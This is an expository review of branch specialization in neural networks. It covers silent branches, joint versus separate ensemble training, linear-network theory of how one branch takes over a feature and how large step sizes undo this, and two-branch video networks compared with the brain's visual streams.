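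But the formula doesn't explain why related features end up in the same branch. A branch that handled close-up horses, distant frogs and a few ships would also satisfy it, provided the totals matched. An explanation has to show why learning one kind of close-up makes a branch more likely to learn another, for instance through competition between branches that learn at different speeds.

The CIFAR-10 experiment also makes it unusually easy for an example to count as solved. With ordinary labels, the target probability for the correct class is 1, which a softmax approaches but never reaches, so every image keeps producing a small error. Brokman and Gilboa instead limited the total scores to between −1 and 1 and calculated the target probabilities from a score of 1 for the correct class and −1 for the other nine. The resulting targets are about 45 percent for the correct class and 6 percent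 for each of the others, which the network can match exactly. They did this to make the scores easier to analyze, but it may also have produced more silent branches than normal training would.

They also conjecture that training settles more because the private factors reach zero than because the shared error does. They reason that few networks fit every image perfectly, so if the gradient is zero for an image that still has an error, the private factor must be zero. Changing one branch would then hardly affect the gradients of the others. In their measurements, first-layer weights interacted almost entirely within branches, which fits this last claim.

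The reasoning has a gap, because training can settle when the gradients cancel on average, even if they aren't zero on each image. For example, one image might push a weight up by 0.3 while another pushes it down by 0.3. In the toy problem, the private factor for a unit's bias can't be zero, because a leaky ReLU's slope is never zero. Successful runs there must therefore end because the shared error disappears.

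### Branches trained separately

Brokman and Gilboa didn't compare their branches with copies trained separately, though they mention earlier work in which separately trained networks were about equally accurate but gave different answers on individual images. A preference for close-ups might arise in the same way, without any interaction between branches. This could not explain silence, because a separately trained copy has to classify every image itself.

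Webb, Reynolds and colleagues (2019), in *To Ensemble or Not Ensemble*, compared joint and separate training in a similar setting. They averaged the networks' scores, which differs from adding them only by a constant factor. In one experiment, they trained 16 small convolutional networks on CIFAR-100, a version of the CIFAR task with 100 classes. Joint training worked better when the networks were simple. As the networks grew from 70,000 to 1.2 million parameters each, the best results came from an increasingly even mixture of joint and separate training.

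With larger DenseNet networks, joint training did worse, and one network dominated. It classified images well alone, while the others performed poorly. Whichever network had the lowest error after three passes through the training images dominated at the end. When Webb and colleagues trained ten convolutional networks jointly, only one developed strong first-layer kernels. They suggest that the weights of the others can stay close to their starting values.

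This looks much like Brokman and Gilboa's silent branches, and it happened without limits on the scores. The network sizes don't match as well, since Webb and colleagues saw no dominance among low-capacity networks, while Brokman and Gilboa's branches have only 80,000 parameters. One possible reason is that CIFAR-10 has a tenth as many classes, so a few small branches may be enough to learn it.

Tissera, Wijesinghe and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-end Data-Dependent Routing in Multi-Path Neural Networks*, trained three identical nine-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and averaged their outputs. Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, ran a larger comparison on ImageNet, where separate training outperformed joint training for all eight designs. The table gives an example from each study.

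| Study | Networks | Images | Error, trained separately | Error, trained jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissera and colleagues | 3 nine-layer networks | CIFAR-10 | 7.87% | 9.41% |
| Webb and colleagues | 4 DenseNets | CIFAR-100 | 17.8% | 22.1% |
| Jeffares and colleagues | 5 ResNet-18s | ImageNet | 31.90% | 37.26% |

A single copy of the nine-layer network had an error of 9.26 percent, so training three copies jointly did not reduce the error. Tissera and colleagues hold that parallel branches tend to learn similar features unless something directs different images to different branches, which is nearly the opposite of what Brokman and Gilboa report. The error rates are consistent with both accounts, because the joint network would do no better than a single copy if all three branches learned the same features or if one branch worked and the other two were silent.

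Jeffares and colleagues identify another problem with interpreting branches whose outputs are added. If one branch's score for "horse" rises by 5 and another's falls by 5, the total and the loss are unchanged, so joint training does nothing to prevent such offsets. In experiments on predicting numbers from tables of data, the researchers subtracted each network's constant offset, which typically removed about half of the apparent diversity among jointly trained networks.

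Offsets like these could make a branch on CIFAR-10 look like a specialist in horses when another branch cancels its output. They could also make a branch count as active when it gives the same output for every image. The division into close-ups and whole bodies is less vulnerable to this problem, because adding a constant to a branch's horse scores doesn't change which horses it ranks highest. Cancellation that varies from image to image could still change the ranking.

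ResNeXt would be a natural place to look for silent branches in a widely used design, since its blocks add the outputs of many identical branches. Webb and colleagues raise the possibility that one branch dominates there too, but leave the question open.

### Residual blocks as branches

Networks of the ResNet family contain sums even when nobody has divided their layers into branches. They consist of residual blocks, each of which calculates something from its input and adds the result to that input. If y₀ is what enters the first block and f_i is the calculation in block i, then

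y_i = y_(i−1) + f_i(y_(i−1))

Writing this out for three blocks gives

y₃ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₁) + f₃(y₂)

The final output is a sum with one term per block, and *Branch Specialization* suggests treating the blocks as parallel branches "to some extent". They are not strictly parallel, because strictly parallel branches would all take y₀ as input, whereas y₁ already contains the first block's output and y₂ contains the output of the first two.

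They report that the blocks typically specialize in very deep residual networks such as ResNet-152. They tentatively explain this by suggesting that a layer's exact depth matters little in such a network, so the blocks act more like parallel branches than successive layers. They also expect individual channels of the running total to respond to unusually many unrelated things, since every block adds to the same channels, and recommend examining the units inside the blocks instead. They don't say what any block specializes in and give no count or figure for these networks, so readers can't check the claim of specialization as they can check the curve detectors in InceptionV1.

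The best evidence that depth matters little comes from Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*. They trained a 110-layer residual network with 54 blocks on CIFAR-10 and deleted one block at a time. The error changed visibly only when they deleted a block that reduces the image's resolution. In VGG, which has no skip connections, deleting any layer reduced accuracy to chance. Swapping blocks in the residual network raised the error gradually, even though later blocks then received input they had never received in training.

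A shallow network with explicitly parallel branches in each block can also perform about as well as a much deeper one. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) describes a 14-layer network with ten parallel branches per block. Its error on CIFAR-10 was 6.42 percent, compared with 6.61 and 6.37 percent for two 110-layer residual networks with the same number of parameters. Depth still matters, since an 8-layer version with 23 branches per block had a higher error of 7.37 percent.

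Residual blocks are only partly comparable to parallel branches. A signal can pass through each block or skip it, so 54 blocks give 2⁵⁴ possible paths. Veit and colleagues found that almost all of the gradient that reached the first layer came from paths through 5 to 17 blocks. They emphasize how short these paths are, but in a purely parallel network no path would pass through more than one block. Unlike Brokman and Gilboa's branches, the blocks also don't receive exactly the same error, because a change in an early block alters the input to all later ones.

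The deletions provide little evidence about specialization, because the researchers measured only the total error. If one block had been indispensable for recognizing horses, deleting it could have raised the error on CIFAR-10 by about 9 percentage points, which they would have noticed. They got comparable results on ImageNet, but each of its 1,000 classes makes up only about 0.1 percent of the images, so they would not have detected a block that mattered only for a single breed of dog. A specialized block might also have a backup elsewhere in the network. Recording the error for each class after every deletion, as Tamura did when silencing the branches of AlexNet, would be a much more sensitive test of what Voss and colleagues saw in ResNet-152.

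## Why one branch takes over a feature: feedback and competition during training

The shared error in Brokman and Gilboa's networks explains how a branch can stop learning, but not why one branch takes over a feature. *Branch Specialization* proposes a positive feedback loop between the early and later layers of a branch. The early layers form features that the later layers can use, and the later layers tend to form features that can be built from those the early layers already provide.

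In AlexNet, the feedback loop might begin if the random starting weights happen to make the first-layer kernels on GPU 2 slightly more sensitive to color than those on GPU 1. Second-layer kernels on GPU 2 can then reduce the error a little faster by combining colors. As their weights for color grow, the corrections they pass back make the first-layer kernels on that GPU more sensitive to color, which makes color even more useful to the second layer. Because chance decides which GPU starts out more sensitive to color, the color kernels could switch GPUs between runs, as Krizhevsky and colleagues reported.

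Voss and colleagues present the loop as an intuition and report no experiment on it. They add that when parts of a network can hardly communicate, it makes sense to keep similar features together, because they probably need to share more information. This may explain why a sorted network would work well, but training adjusts weights in small steps and never compares layouts, so something like the feedback loop would still have to produce the sorting.

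### Branches without nonlinear steps

Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice (2022) modeled part of the feedback loop mathematically in *Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways*. Each layer in their parallel branches multiplies its input by a weight matrix, with no ReLU or other nonlinearity. The network adds the branches' outputs, and training reduces the squared difference between this sum and the target.

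The layers of a linear branch multiply out to a single matrix, so the network can't compute anything that one layer couldn't. Training is still complicated because the effect of changing one layer depends on the weights in all the other layers of the branch.

Voss and colleagues applied singular value decomposition to InceptionV1's weights. Here, the same method makes the problem manageable because it splits the correlations between the inputs and the targets into components, each with its own strength (the singular value). In this model, each component counts as a feature. Shi and colleagues show that each component develops separately in very wide networks with random starting weights. Training is complete when the branches' contributions to each component add up to its strength.

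Their example task is to learn which of 15 properties each of eight objects has. One property belongs to all eight objects, two belong to four objects each, four belong to two each, and eight belong to one each. The components follow this hierarchy:

| Component | Strength |
|---|---|
| What all eight objects have in common | 3.9 |
| The difference between the two groups of four | 2.6 |
| The difference between the pairs within each group (two components) | 1.7 each |
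| The difference between the objects within each pair (four components) | 1.0 each |

Two branches could each contribute half of a component, or one could contribute all of it. The sum and the loss would be the same either way, so only the course of training can determine how the branches divide the component.

### The competition for one component

In the simplest case, a branch has L layers and carries the component with the same weight, w, in each of them. Its contribution is then w multiplied by itself L times, or w^L. With two branches and a target of 1, the remaining error is

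e = 1 − w₁^L − w₂^L

and the loss is ½e². If we change the weight in one layer, the branch's contribution changes in proportion to the product of its other L − 1 weights. Under gradient flow, the idealization of gradient descent in which the steps are infinitely small, each weight therefore grows at the rate

dw/dt = e × w^(L−1)

The simplest form of the feedback loop is the factor w^(L−1), which is separate for each branch and makes a layer learn a component faster when the other layers of its branch already carry it.

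With two layers, the rate is e × w, so both weights grow by the same percentage at any moment and their ratio never changes. With three layers, the rate is e × w², so the larger weight grows by a higher percentage and its lead increases. The reciprocal 1/w then falls at the rate e in both branches, so the difference between the two reciprocals stays constant. With four layers, the difference between the two values of 1/w² stays constant.

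These constants are enough to calculate the outcome. Suppose the weights start at 0.11 in one branch and 0.10 in the other:

- With two layers, the ratio of the weights stays at 1.1. The contributions are the squares of the weights, so their ratio is 1.21, and the final shares are about 55 and 45 percent.
- With three layers, the reciprocals start at 9.09 and 10, a difference of 0.91. The weights that preserve this difference and whose cubes add up to 1 are 0.954 and 0.511. The first branch ends up with 87 percent of the component and the second with 13 percent.
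- With four layers, the difference between the values of 1/w² is 17.4. The final weights are 0.999 and 0.233, and the shares are 99.7 and 0.3 percent.

Part of this is due to smaller starting contributions rather than depth itself. A branch with a weight of 0.10 in every layer starts with a contribution of 0.01 if it has two layers but only 0.0001 if it has four. Deeper branches therefore start further from the target, which gives the leading one more time to pull ahead. We can remove this effect by starting the two branches at contributions of 0.0121 and 0.0100 at every depth.

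| Layers per branch | Final shares with the same starting weights | Final shares with the same starting contributions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55 / 45 | 55 / 45 |
| 3 | 87 / 13 | 66 / 34 |
| 4 | 99.7 / 0.3 | 76 / 24 |

Greater depth still favors the leading branch, but much less strongly, so how completely one branch takes over depends on both the size of the starting weights and the number of layers.

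Two-layer branches are a special case because, as Xie and colleagues explained, together they form one ordinary hidden layer. Shi and colleagues likewise call the notion of a branch arbitrary at that depth. AlexNet's first split is deep enough for one branch to take over a feature, since each branch has three layers if the third-layer weights applied to its output count as its last layer. By the same count, InceptionV1's 5×5 branches also have three.

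A related formula in Kim and Lee (2026), *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, needs a correction. It gives the ratio of the growth rates of two branches' contributions as the ratio of the contributions raised to the power L − 1. That exponent is right for the weights in each layer. For a whole branch's contribution, s = w^L, the chain rule gives

ds/dt = L × w^(L−1) × dw/dt = L × e × s^(2−2/L)

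The exponent is therefore 2 − 2/L. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (Kleinman, Achille and Soatto, 2023) uses this exponent for the strength of a product of layers. With three layers, it is 4/3 instead of the printed 2. With 20 layers, as in one of Kim and Lee's experiments, it is 1.9 instead of the printed 19. The printed exponent greatly exaggerates the leading branch's advantage in deep networks. Kim and Lee's appendix has the correct equation for the weights, and their results on step size don't depend on the printed ratio.

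### What the simulations show

Shi and colleagues trained two-branch networks with 1,000 units per layer on the eight-object task. With two layers per branch, the branches shared the components roughly evenly. The division was already uneven with three and four layers, and with seven, each of the strongest components was mostly in one branch or the other. Networks with ReLU or Tanh (another common nonlinear step, which keeps its output between −1 and 1) showed the same general trend.

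These results come from individual networks, without statistics from repeated training runs, so they don't show how often one branch fails to take over a feature. The researchers trained the seven-layer network from two random starts, and both times the strongest components concentrated in single branches, though not always the same ones.

The takeover depends on small random differences between branches at the start of training. In an infinitely wide network, these differences average out, so identical branches start with the same strength for every component and always share each component evenly. A network of finite width starts with some imbalance, which depth amplifies. Shi and colleagues expect larger imbalances in practice because people often choose larger starting weights than the theory assumes.

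### An early handicap

If a small initial lead can determine which branch learns a feature, holding one branch back early in training should make the other learn it. Kleinman and colleagues tested this by temporarily freezing one branch's weights. The frozen branch still contributed its output, so the other branch had to learn only what was missing.

In the three-layer calculation, even a short handicap of this kind has a large effect. Suppose both branches start with a weight of 0.10 in each layer, and we block the second until the first reaches 0.11. Training then proceeds as in the example above, and the first branch ends up with 87 percent. The block lasts only about a tenth of the time that two unblocked branches would need to learn half the component.

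Kleinman and colleagues calculated the effect for branches with 2 to 13 layers, blocking one branch for the first 15 of 1,000 passes through the training data. The other branch ended up with more of the component, and the effect grew with depth. A block of the same length starting at pass 100 made almost no difference, because the network had already learned the component and the error was close to zero, leaving almost nothing for either branch to learn.

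They also trained four-layer branches on the eight-object task and blocked one of them for 150 passes at different times. Training learns strong components before weak ones, so the effect depended on the timing:

- A block from the start gave all eight components to the other branch.
- A block from pass 400 affected only the four weakest components, which the network hadn't yet learned. The branches shared the others equally.
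- A block from pass 750 had a negligible effect.

Sharing was equal in the experiments of Kleinman and colleagues but uneven in the four-layer branches of Shi and colleagues, probably because depth can amplify a lead only if one branch starts ahead. Kleinman and colleagues gave both branches practically the same starting strengths, whereas Shi and colleagues drew every weight at random.

Another experiment, modeled on a 1972 study of competition between the eyes, shows that a branch blocked early in training can still learn. Kleinman and colleagues blocked one of two three-layer branches for the first 200 passes and permanently prevented the other from carrying the second-strongest component. Once released, the blocked branch learned that component and no others, because the other branch had already removed the rest of the error.

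Networks with ReLU or Tanh responded similarly to a block. However, these networks had no convolutional layers, and their task was the small table of objects and properties. In AlexNet, a researcher could slow down one half during the first pass through the images and then see which kernels it forms.

### How large steps can undo a takeover

Gradient flow assumes infinitely small steps, but real training takes steps of a definite size, η. Near a solution, one step changes each branch's contribution by about η × e × L × s^(2−2/L). If we add up these changes, the new error is

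e × (1 − ηλ), where λ = L × (s₁^(2−2/L) + s₂^(2−2/L) + …)

Here λ is the sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss at the solution. If ηλ is between 1 and 2, each step overshoots by less than the one before. If ηλ is above 2, the overshoots grow, so gradient descent can settle only where the sharpness is below 2/η.

With more than two layers, the exponent 2 − 2/L is above 1, so dividing a component among branches lowers the sum. Kim and Lee prove that equal shares give the lowest sharpness. Compared with a single branch that carries everything, equal sharing among H branches multiplies the sharpness by

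H^(2/L−1)

For two three-layer branches and a target of 1, this factor is 0.79. The table includes the 87/13 division from the earlier example.

| Final shares | Sharpness | Largest stable step |
|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 3.00 | 0.67 |
| 87 / 13 | 2.68 | 0.75 |
| 50 / 50 | 2.38 | 0.84 |

A step size between 0.67 and 0.84 thus rules out a complete takeover but allows equal shares. Early in training, the weights are small and the sharpness is low, so one branch pulls ahead as it does under gradient flow. As that branch approaches the target, the sharpness rises above 2/η, and the error begins to alternate between positive and negative.

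The alternating corrections don't quite cancel. Suppose the three-layer branches have weights of 1 and 0.5, the step size is 0.7, and the error is first 0.1 and then −0.1. The first step raises the weights to 1.070 and 0.5175, and the second lowers them to 0.990 and 0.499. The larger weight loses about 1 percent and the smaller one 0.25 percent. Over many pairs of steps, these losses shift part of the component to the weaker branch.

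The shift stops when the sharpness reaches 2/η, which can happen well before the shares are equal. In the three-layer example, the formula gives shares of about 95 and 5 percent for a step size of 0.7, and 73 and 27 percent for a step size of 0.8. The branches share the component equally only at 0.84, and above that even equal shares are unstable. The restored symmetry in Kim and Lee's title is therefore complete only near the top of the range of step sizes.

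Weak components may remain in one branch even when strong ones don't. With a target of 0.5 instead of 1, the sharpness of a complete takeover is only 1.19, so it is stable for step sizes up to 1.68. The step size that divides the stronger component equally across branches would leave this weaker one in a single branch.

Kim and Lee tested the theory mainly on deep linear networks, including one with two 20-layer branches. They also trained a small two-branch Tanh network with three layers per branch. In that network, one branch took over the component at a small step size, and the branches shared it at a large one. Tanh networks like this typically needed slightly larger steps than linear ones to share the component fully. None of the networks tested was convolutional or trained on photographs.

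The proof shows only that imbalances shrink near the equal solution if the sharpness stays close to 2/η, a condition that Kim and Lee take from earlier theory. They don't prove that training always reaches that region after a takeover, though their experiments suggest that it often does.

AlexNet's color division survived training with ordinary step sizes, so such steps don't always undo specialization. It is unclear whether AlexNet's steps were large in the sense of this theory, which assumes a squared loss and corrections based on the whole training set. A more direct test would compare color separation in AlexNets that differ only in the step size used to train them. Results from Tamura's networks can't settle the question because their batch sizes differed too.

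### Branches of different depths

One branch can gain a lead through a difference in depth rather than by chance. If two branches start with the same small contribution and training uses small steps, the shallower one grows faster and takes over. According to Kim and Lee, large steps override this advantage and restore a balanced division. They base this on experiments with pairs of branches with different numbers of layers, each trained at the largest step size for which a stable solution exists.

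According to the sharpness formula, for a three-layer and a seven-layer branch with a target of 1, sharpness is lowest when the three-layer branch has about 81 percent of the component. This suggests that large steps prevent that branch from taking the whole component but still leave it with most.

Kim and Lee also write that a shallow branch takes over more sharply than a deep one. With a target of 1, their formula gives the opposite result, with a sharpness of 3 for three layers and 7 for seven layers. For these depths, their claim holds only if the target is below about 0.11.

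In InceptionV1, the black-and-white detectors of mixed3a formed in the 5×5 branch, although the 1×1 branch is one layer shallower. If depth decided which branch takes over a feature, the shallower branch should take over any feature that both can form. So either the 1×1 branch can't form these detectors or something else outweighed depth.

### Why related features end up together

So far, the theory explains how one branch can take over one feature. In most training runs of AlexNet, however, a whole family of color features gathers in the same half.

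If components compete independently and each is equally likely to go to either of two branches, ten color components will all end up in the same branch with probability

2 × (1/2)^10 = 1/512

The probability depends on how many components color has. With three, it would be 1/4, which is still too low to explain a division that appears in almost every run. Three components would probably also be too few to describe AlexNet's roughly 48 color kernels.

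Shi and colleagues mention AlexNet's division as a related observation, but they don't explain why features of one kind gather in one branch. They describe the assignment of components to branches as random and caution that their result doesn't imply that separate components prefer different branches. The model therefore predicts that each branch will contain some color and some brightness components.

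That prediction looks more like the small clusters that Voss and colleagues tentatively describe in AlexNet's later layers. By the same count, the second split has four layers per branch, so takeovers should be more complete there than in the first split.

A general advantage for one branch doesn't explain the specialization either. If one branch started with larger weights throughout, or if we blocked the other at the start, the favored branch would lead in every component. The color and brightness features would then all end up in that branch.

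The theory needs a reason why having one color feature makes a branch more likely to acquire another. Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, found an advantage for shared structure that might provide one. They studied linear networks with gates, which switch connections on or off for each input. In their main task, the network receives an item from one of M sources and has to produce the matching output at one of M destinations. There are M² possible routes, and the network can either send them all through one hidden layer or give each route its own.

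Sharing speeds up learning because every route contributes corrections to the weights it uses. If P routes share a hidden layer, its weights change at a rate proportional to P, and those in the layers before and after it change at a rate proportional to √P. With ten sources and ten destinations, a hidden layer that serves all 100 routes starts learning 100 times as fast as one that serves a single route. If a network contains both shared and separate paths, the shared path removes most of the error before the separate ones can learn much.

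In simulations, shared structure reliably dominated once training included about 40 percent of the routes. A network that had learned the shared structure could also handle routes it had not been trained on. Saxe and colleagues found the same threshold with rotated handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, but only networks with small initial weights could handle the untrained routes.

Something similar could happen in a branch of an image-recognition network. If ten later features all use the same color contrast, an early kernel that detects it receives corrections from all ten and develops faster. Once the kernel exists, other later features in that branch can use it too.

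However, the equations in *The Neural Race Reduction* don't establish this. They treat each component separately, so sharing speeds up learning of the same component across several routes but doesn't link that component to others. The paper also specifies the gates in advance and compares ready-made arrangements, whereas AlexNet's halves develop their division during training. An advantage for sharing would also favor putting everything shareable into one branch, which doesn't explain the brightness features in the other half.

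The nonlinear steps that these theories leave out may explain why related features end up in the same branch. In a linear network, a branch can carry one component without the others, and the network can add them up after the branches merge. With ReLUs, a feature may depend on several others at once. For example, InceptionV1's black-and-white detectors respond only when none of many color features is active. A kernel can compute this before the branches merge only if all those color features reach it through its own branch. A branch that already has most of them would therefore gain more from another color feature than a branch that has none.

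This would be the feedback loop that Voss and colleagues describe, acting on a family of features instead of a single one. None of these studies derives or tests it. Shi and colleagues trained networks with ReLU, but they measured only whether each component concentrated in one branch. A version of their task with two families of features, where the outputs depend on nonlinear combinations within each family, could show whether the families separate. With linear branches, the features in each family should scatter at random, so comparing linear and ReLU networks would show what the ReLUs contribute.

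## Two-branch video networks and the brain's visual streams

The theories of competition between branches don't explain why a whole family of features gathers in one branch. In some networks trained on video, object features and motion features separate into different branches. Researchers trying to explain a similar division in the brain observed this and proposed a reason for it.

### The ventral and dorsal streams

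Visual signals travel through the mammalian cortex along two main routes. The ventral stream mostly processes what an object is, while the dorsal stream mostly processes where it is and how it moves. Damage to the ventral stream may impair object recognition, while damage to the dorsal stream may impair motion perception (Bakhtiari, Mineault and colleagues, 2021, *The functional specialization of visual cortex emerges from training parallel pathways*).

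A network with exactly two branches simplifies the brain's visual system. *Understanding Cortical Streams from a Computational Perspective* (Han and Sereno, 2024) points to evidence that the dorsal stream also responds to shape and the ventral stream to position. The review *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* describes at least three pathways within the dorsal stream, a proposal for up to six systems within the ventral stream, and evidence for a third stream that helps us perceive other people's behavior.

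### One branch or two

Bakhtiari and colleagues used versions of ResNet whose kernels extend over several video frames, so they can respond to motion. The one-branch network has an ordinary convolutional layer followed by ten residual blocks. The two-branch network splits after that layer into two series of ten blocks, each with half as many channels, and concatenates their outputs at the end. Because the branches have no connections between them, the network has 285,000 parameters instead of 435,000.

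The branches have the same design, receive the same input and train on the same task, so they differ only in their random starting weights. The task is to predict what comes next in a video. The network converts short blocks of frames into lists of numbers (representations), summarizes the most recent blocks, and predicts the representations of the next few. The loss for one prediction is

loss = −log [ exp(p · z) / Σ exp(p · z′) ]

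where p is the prediction, z is the representation that the network calculates from the actual future frames, and the sum covers representations z′ of other moments. The product p · z is large when the two lists are similar, so the loss falls as the prediction comes to resemble the true future more than the wrong ones. This method, called contrastive predictive coding, uses no labels for objects or motion.

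The researchers compared the networks with recordings from the Allen Brain Observatory, a public collection of measurements from the visual cortex of mice. The mice watched 30-second natural movies while a microscope recorded the activity of neurons in five visual areas.

Bakhtiari and colleagues compared each layer of a network with each brain area much as Tamura compared AlexNet's branches, but used pairs of 15-frame movie blocks instead of pairs of images. Because neural recordings are noisy, the researchers expressed each score as a percentage of the highest score the recordings allow.

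The researchers sorted the five areas by their resemblance to VISlm, which earlier studies describe as the most ventral area, and VISam, the most dorsal. This put VISal with VISam on the dorsal side and the other three areas on the ventral side. They acknowledge that the two streams are less distinct in mice than in primates.

### What the branches learned

The one-branch network matched the ventral areas better than an untrained network did, but it matched VISam no better. In the two-branch network, one branch resembled the ventral areas, and the other resembled VISam much more closely than the one-branch network had. The match with two of the ventral areas was slightly worse than in the one-branch network.

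The improvement on the dorsal side comes from VISam alone. For VISal, the best score was about the same in both networks, and in the two-branch network it came from a layer only about a fifth of the way through the branch.

Bakhtiari and colleagues compared the networks by their best-matching layers. A two-branch network has about twice as many layers to choose from, which could raise its best score even if the second branch learned nothing special. But a four-branch network has still more layers, and it matched every area less well than the two-branch network.

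The researchers also tested each branch on two recognition tasks that don't depend on the mouse data. They froze the trained weights and trained a linear classifier on each branch's output. In one task, the classifier labeled CIFAR-10 photographs. In the other, it identified which of four directions some dots were drifting in while the rest moved at random. The researchers also checked whether neurons in VISam or VISlm better predicted each unit's activity, and called the unit dorsal-like if VISam did.

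| | Dorsal-like units | Object accuracy (chance: 10%) | Motion accuracy (chance: 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-branch network | 39.0% | 58.8% | 43.9% |
| Ventral-like branch | 17.0% | 38.1% | 26.9% |
| Dorsal-like branch | 60.1% | 33.2% | 73.8% |

The branches differ far more in motion recognition than in object recognition. The ventral-like branch is barely above chance at identifying the direction of motion, but it beats the dorsal-like branch on objects by only five percentage points. The one-branch network recognizes objects much better than either branch. Part of its advantage may come from giving the classifier twice as many channels. Testing a classifier on both branches' combined output could check this.

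An average of 38.5 percent of the units in the two branches are dorsal-like, almost exactly the share in the one-branch network. By this measure, the split put most of the dorsal-like units in one branch without increasing their overall share. Voss and colleagues suggest the same for color.

But sorting alone doesn't explain why motion accuracy rose from 43.9 to 73.8 percent. The separated units may represent motion better, or they may hold the same information in a form the classifier can use more easily.

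The dorsal-like branch also handled noise better. Its accuracy fell much less than the ventral-like branch's when only half the dots moved together, and it improved when the dots moved for longer. Bakhtiari and colleagues also generated the videos that most excite each branch. The ventral-like branch's videos contain mostly static textures with some local movement, while the dorsal-like branch's contain mostly motion spread across the picture.

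### Why objects and motion might separate

A network that predicts the next frame of a video of a running dog needs information about both the dog's appearance and its movement. These require different features, because recognizing the dog in any pose means ignoring its motion, and a detector of leftward movement has to respond to any moving object. Bakhtiari and colleagues suggest that a one-branch network has limited capacity for both and learns object features at the expense of motion features, possibly because object features reduce the loss more. A second branch provides separate units for motion features.

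Measurements during training fit this explanation. In the one-branch network, resemblance to VISam tended to fall when resemblance to VISlm rose (a correlation of −0.54). The correlation was weaker in the two-branch network (−0.18). But both scores come from comparisons with mouse neurons, so they don't directly show that object features were displacing motion features. The researchers propose training on artificial videos in which they can control shape and motion separately.

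If the explanation is right, it suggests why whole families of features might separate. An early layer that discards motion information leaves less of it for the later layers of its branch, which pushes them toward object features. Residual blocks weaken this effect because they add to their input instead of replacing it, so some motion information can still reach later layers.

This reasoning applies less well to AlexNet, because color and brightness features don't obviously need to ignore each other in the same way.

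### Training with labels

To test whether two branches and video data are enough for the branches to specialize, Bakhtiari and colleagues trained the same networks to name the action in each clip. Both branches became ventral-like and similar to each other, and neither the one-branch nor the two-branch network matched VISam well. This may be because the network can recognize many actions from objects and surroundings, such as a pool for swimming, without representing much motion.

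The predictive and action networks differed in more than their training task. The predictive networks trained with batches of 40 samples for 100 passes through the data, and the action networks with batches of 256 for 300 passes, at half the learning rate. In Tamura's versions of AlexNet, color separation tended to be stronger with smaller batches, so batch size could matter here too. Training both kinds of network with several batch sizes would separate the effect of batch size from that of the training task.

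The result also differs from that of an earlier study, in which a network trained to recognize actions partly matched the human dorsal stream. Bakhtiari and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier study's use of fMRI, a brain-scanning method that they expect to miss some fast responses to movement. The two studies also compared different species. Bakhtiari and colleagues caution that another combination of labeled tasks might produce both kinds of branch.

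### What decides which branch handles motion

Seven of ten training runs from different random starts produced one ventral-like and one dorsal-like branch. Two produced two ventral-like branches, and one produced two dorsal-like branches. Flachot and Gegenfurtner found AlexNet's color division to be more reliable.

The split in seven out of ten runs could be due to chance. If each branch became dorsal-like or ventral-like independently, with equal probability, the two would differ in half of all runs, and at least seven runs in ten would show a split about 17 percent of the time. But equal probability may be the wrong assumption, because a one-branch network becomes ventral-like. If a branch on its own became dorsal-like only one time in ten, the two would differ in 18 percent of runs, and fewer than one in 2,000 sets of ten runs would have at least seven splits. Training single branches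 of half width from many initializations would show which assumption is closer to the truth.

Runs with a split were slightly more accurate on the prediction task, at 93.9 percent compared with 91.8 percent. This is weak evidence that the split helps, because one of the two groups had only three runs.

Bakhtiari (2022), in *Modeling specialized pathways of mammalian visual system with Artificial Neural Networks*, reports that the branches' roles depend mainly on slight differences between their starting weights. To control the roles, Bakhtiari and Blake Richards gave one branch an extra task, estimating the observer's own movement (self-motion). Research on monkeys suggested this choice. According to *STSBench*, Mineault and colleagues concluded that the dorsal stream is optimized for estimating self-motion.

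The additional task made that branch better at motion but couldn't fully determine which role each branch took. Training one branch on self-motion before the joint training fully determined the roles, which agrees with the calculations for linear branches. Freezing one branch, as Kleinman and colleagues did, gives the other a lead in everything the network is learning at the time. Pretraining on self-motion instead gives a branch a lead in one kind of feature, so the other can specialize in objects.

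### Different inputs or tasks for each branch

Many two-branch video networks have a division of labor built in. In SlowFast, one branch receives few frames per second and mostly learns what things look like, while the other receives many and captures rapid motion. Bakhtiari and colleagues found that a SlowFast network trained to recognize actions matched VISal and one of the ventral areas better than their own networks did. It matched VISam no better than an ordinary action-recognition network did. SlowFast had also trained on about 50 times as many clips as their own networks, so the different frame rates may not explain the improvement.

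According to *ReGraph* (2026), Choi and colleagues (2023) went further by giving their branches different inputs and different tasks. The inputs imitated two types of cell in the retina, and one branch learned spatial attention while the other learned object recognition. The branches matched the corresponding streams in human fMRI recordings. This match supports the model as a description of the brain, but it isn't evidence that specialization arises by itself, because the researchers assigned the roles.

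*ReGraph* credits Bakhtiari and colleagues with showing that the two-branch design alone can produce the division into ventral-like and dorsal-like branches. Bakhtiari and colleagues' own results contradict this, because both branches became ventral-like when they trained networks with the same design on action recognition.

Training on separate tasks can also divide a network that has no branches. *Visual pathways from the perspective of cost functions* (2017) describes networks trained on pairs of tasks, in which the extent to which the tasks shared features depended on how related they were. It argues that two unrelated tasks, together with pressure to keep connections short, would probably produce separate pathways in the brain. But even in the network trained on unrelated tasks, every layer had some features that contributed to both.

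### Streams without branches

In a 2023 preprint, *A single computational objective drives specialization of streams in visual cortex*, Finzi, Margalit and colleagues offer an explanation of the streams that requires neither branches nor separate tasks. They gave each unit in a network a position in space, as neurons have in the cortex, and trained the network without labels while encouraging nearby units to respond similarly. The network predicted human fMRI responses in three streams (ventral, dorsal and lateral) and reproduced their spatial separation. Networks trained for the behavior each stream is thought to support did worse.

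Unlike AlexNet's training, this network's training rewards keeping related features together, so small neighborhoods of similar units would be expected. But the rule about close neighbors unexpectedly produced divisions as large as whole streams. *Topographic DCNNs trained on a single self-supervised task capture the functional organization*, an earlier account of the work, reports that the network best matched human data when it was trained without labels and the spatial rule had the right weight.

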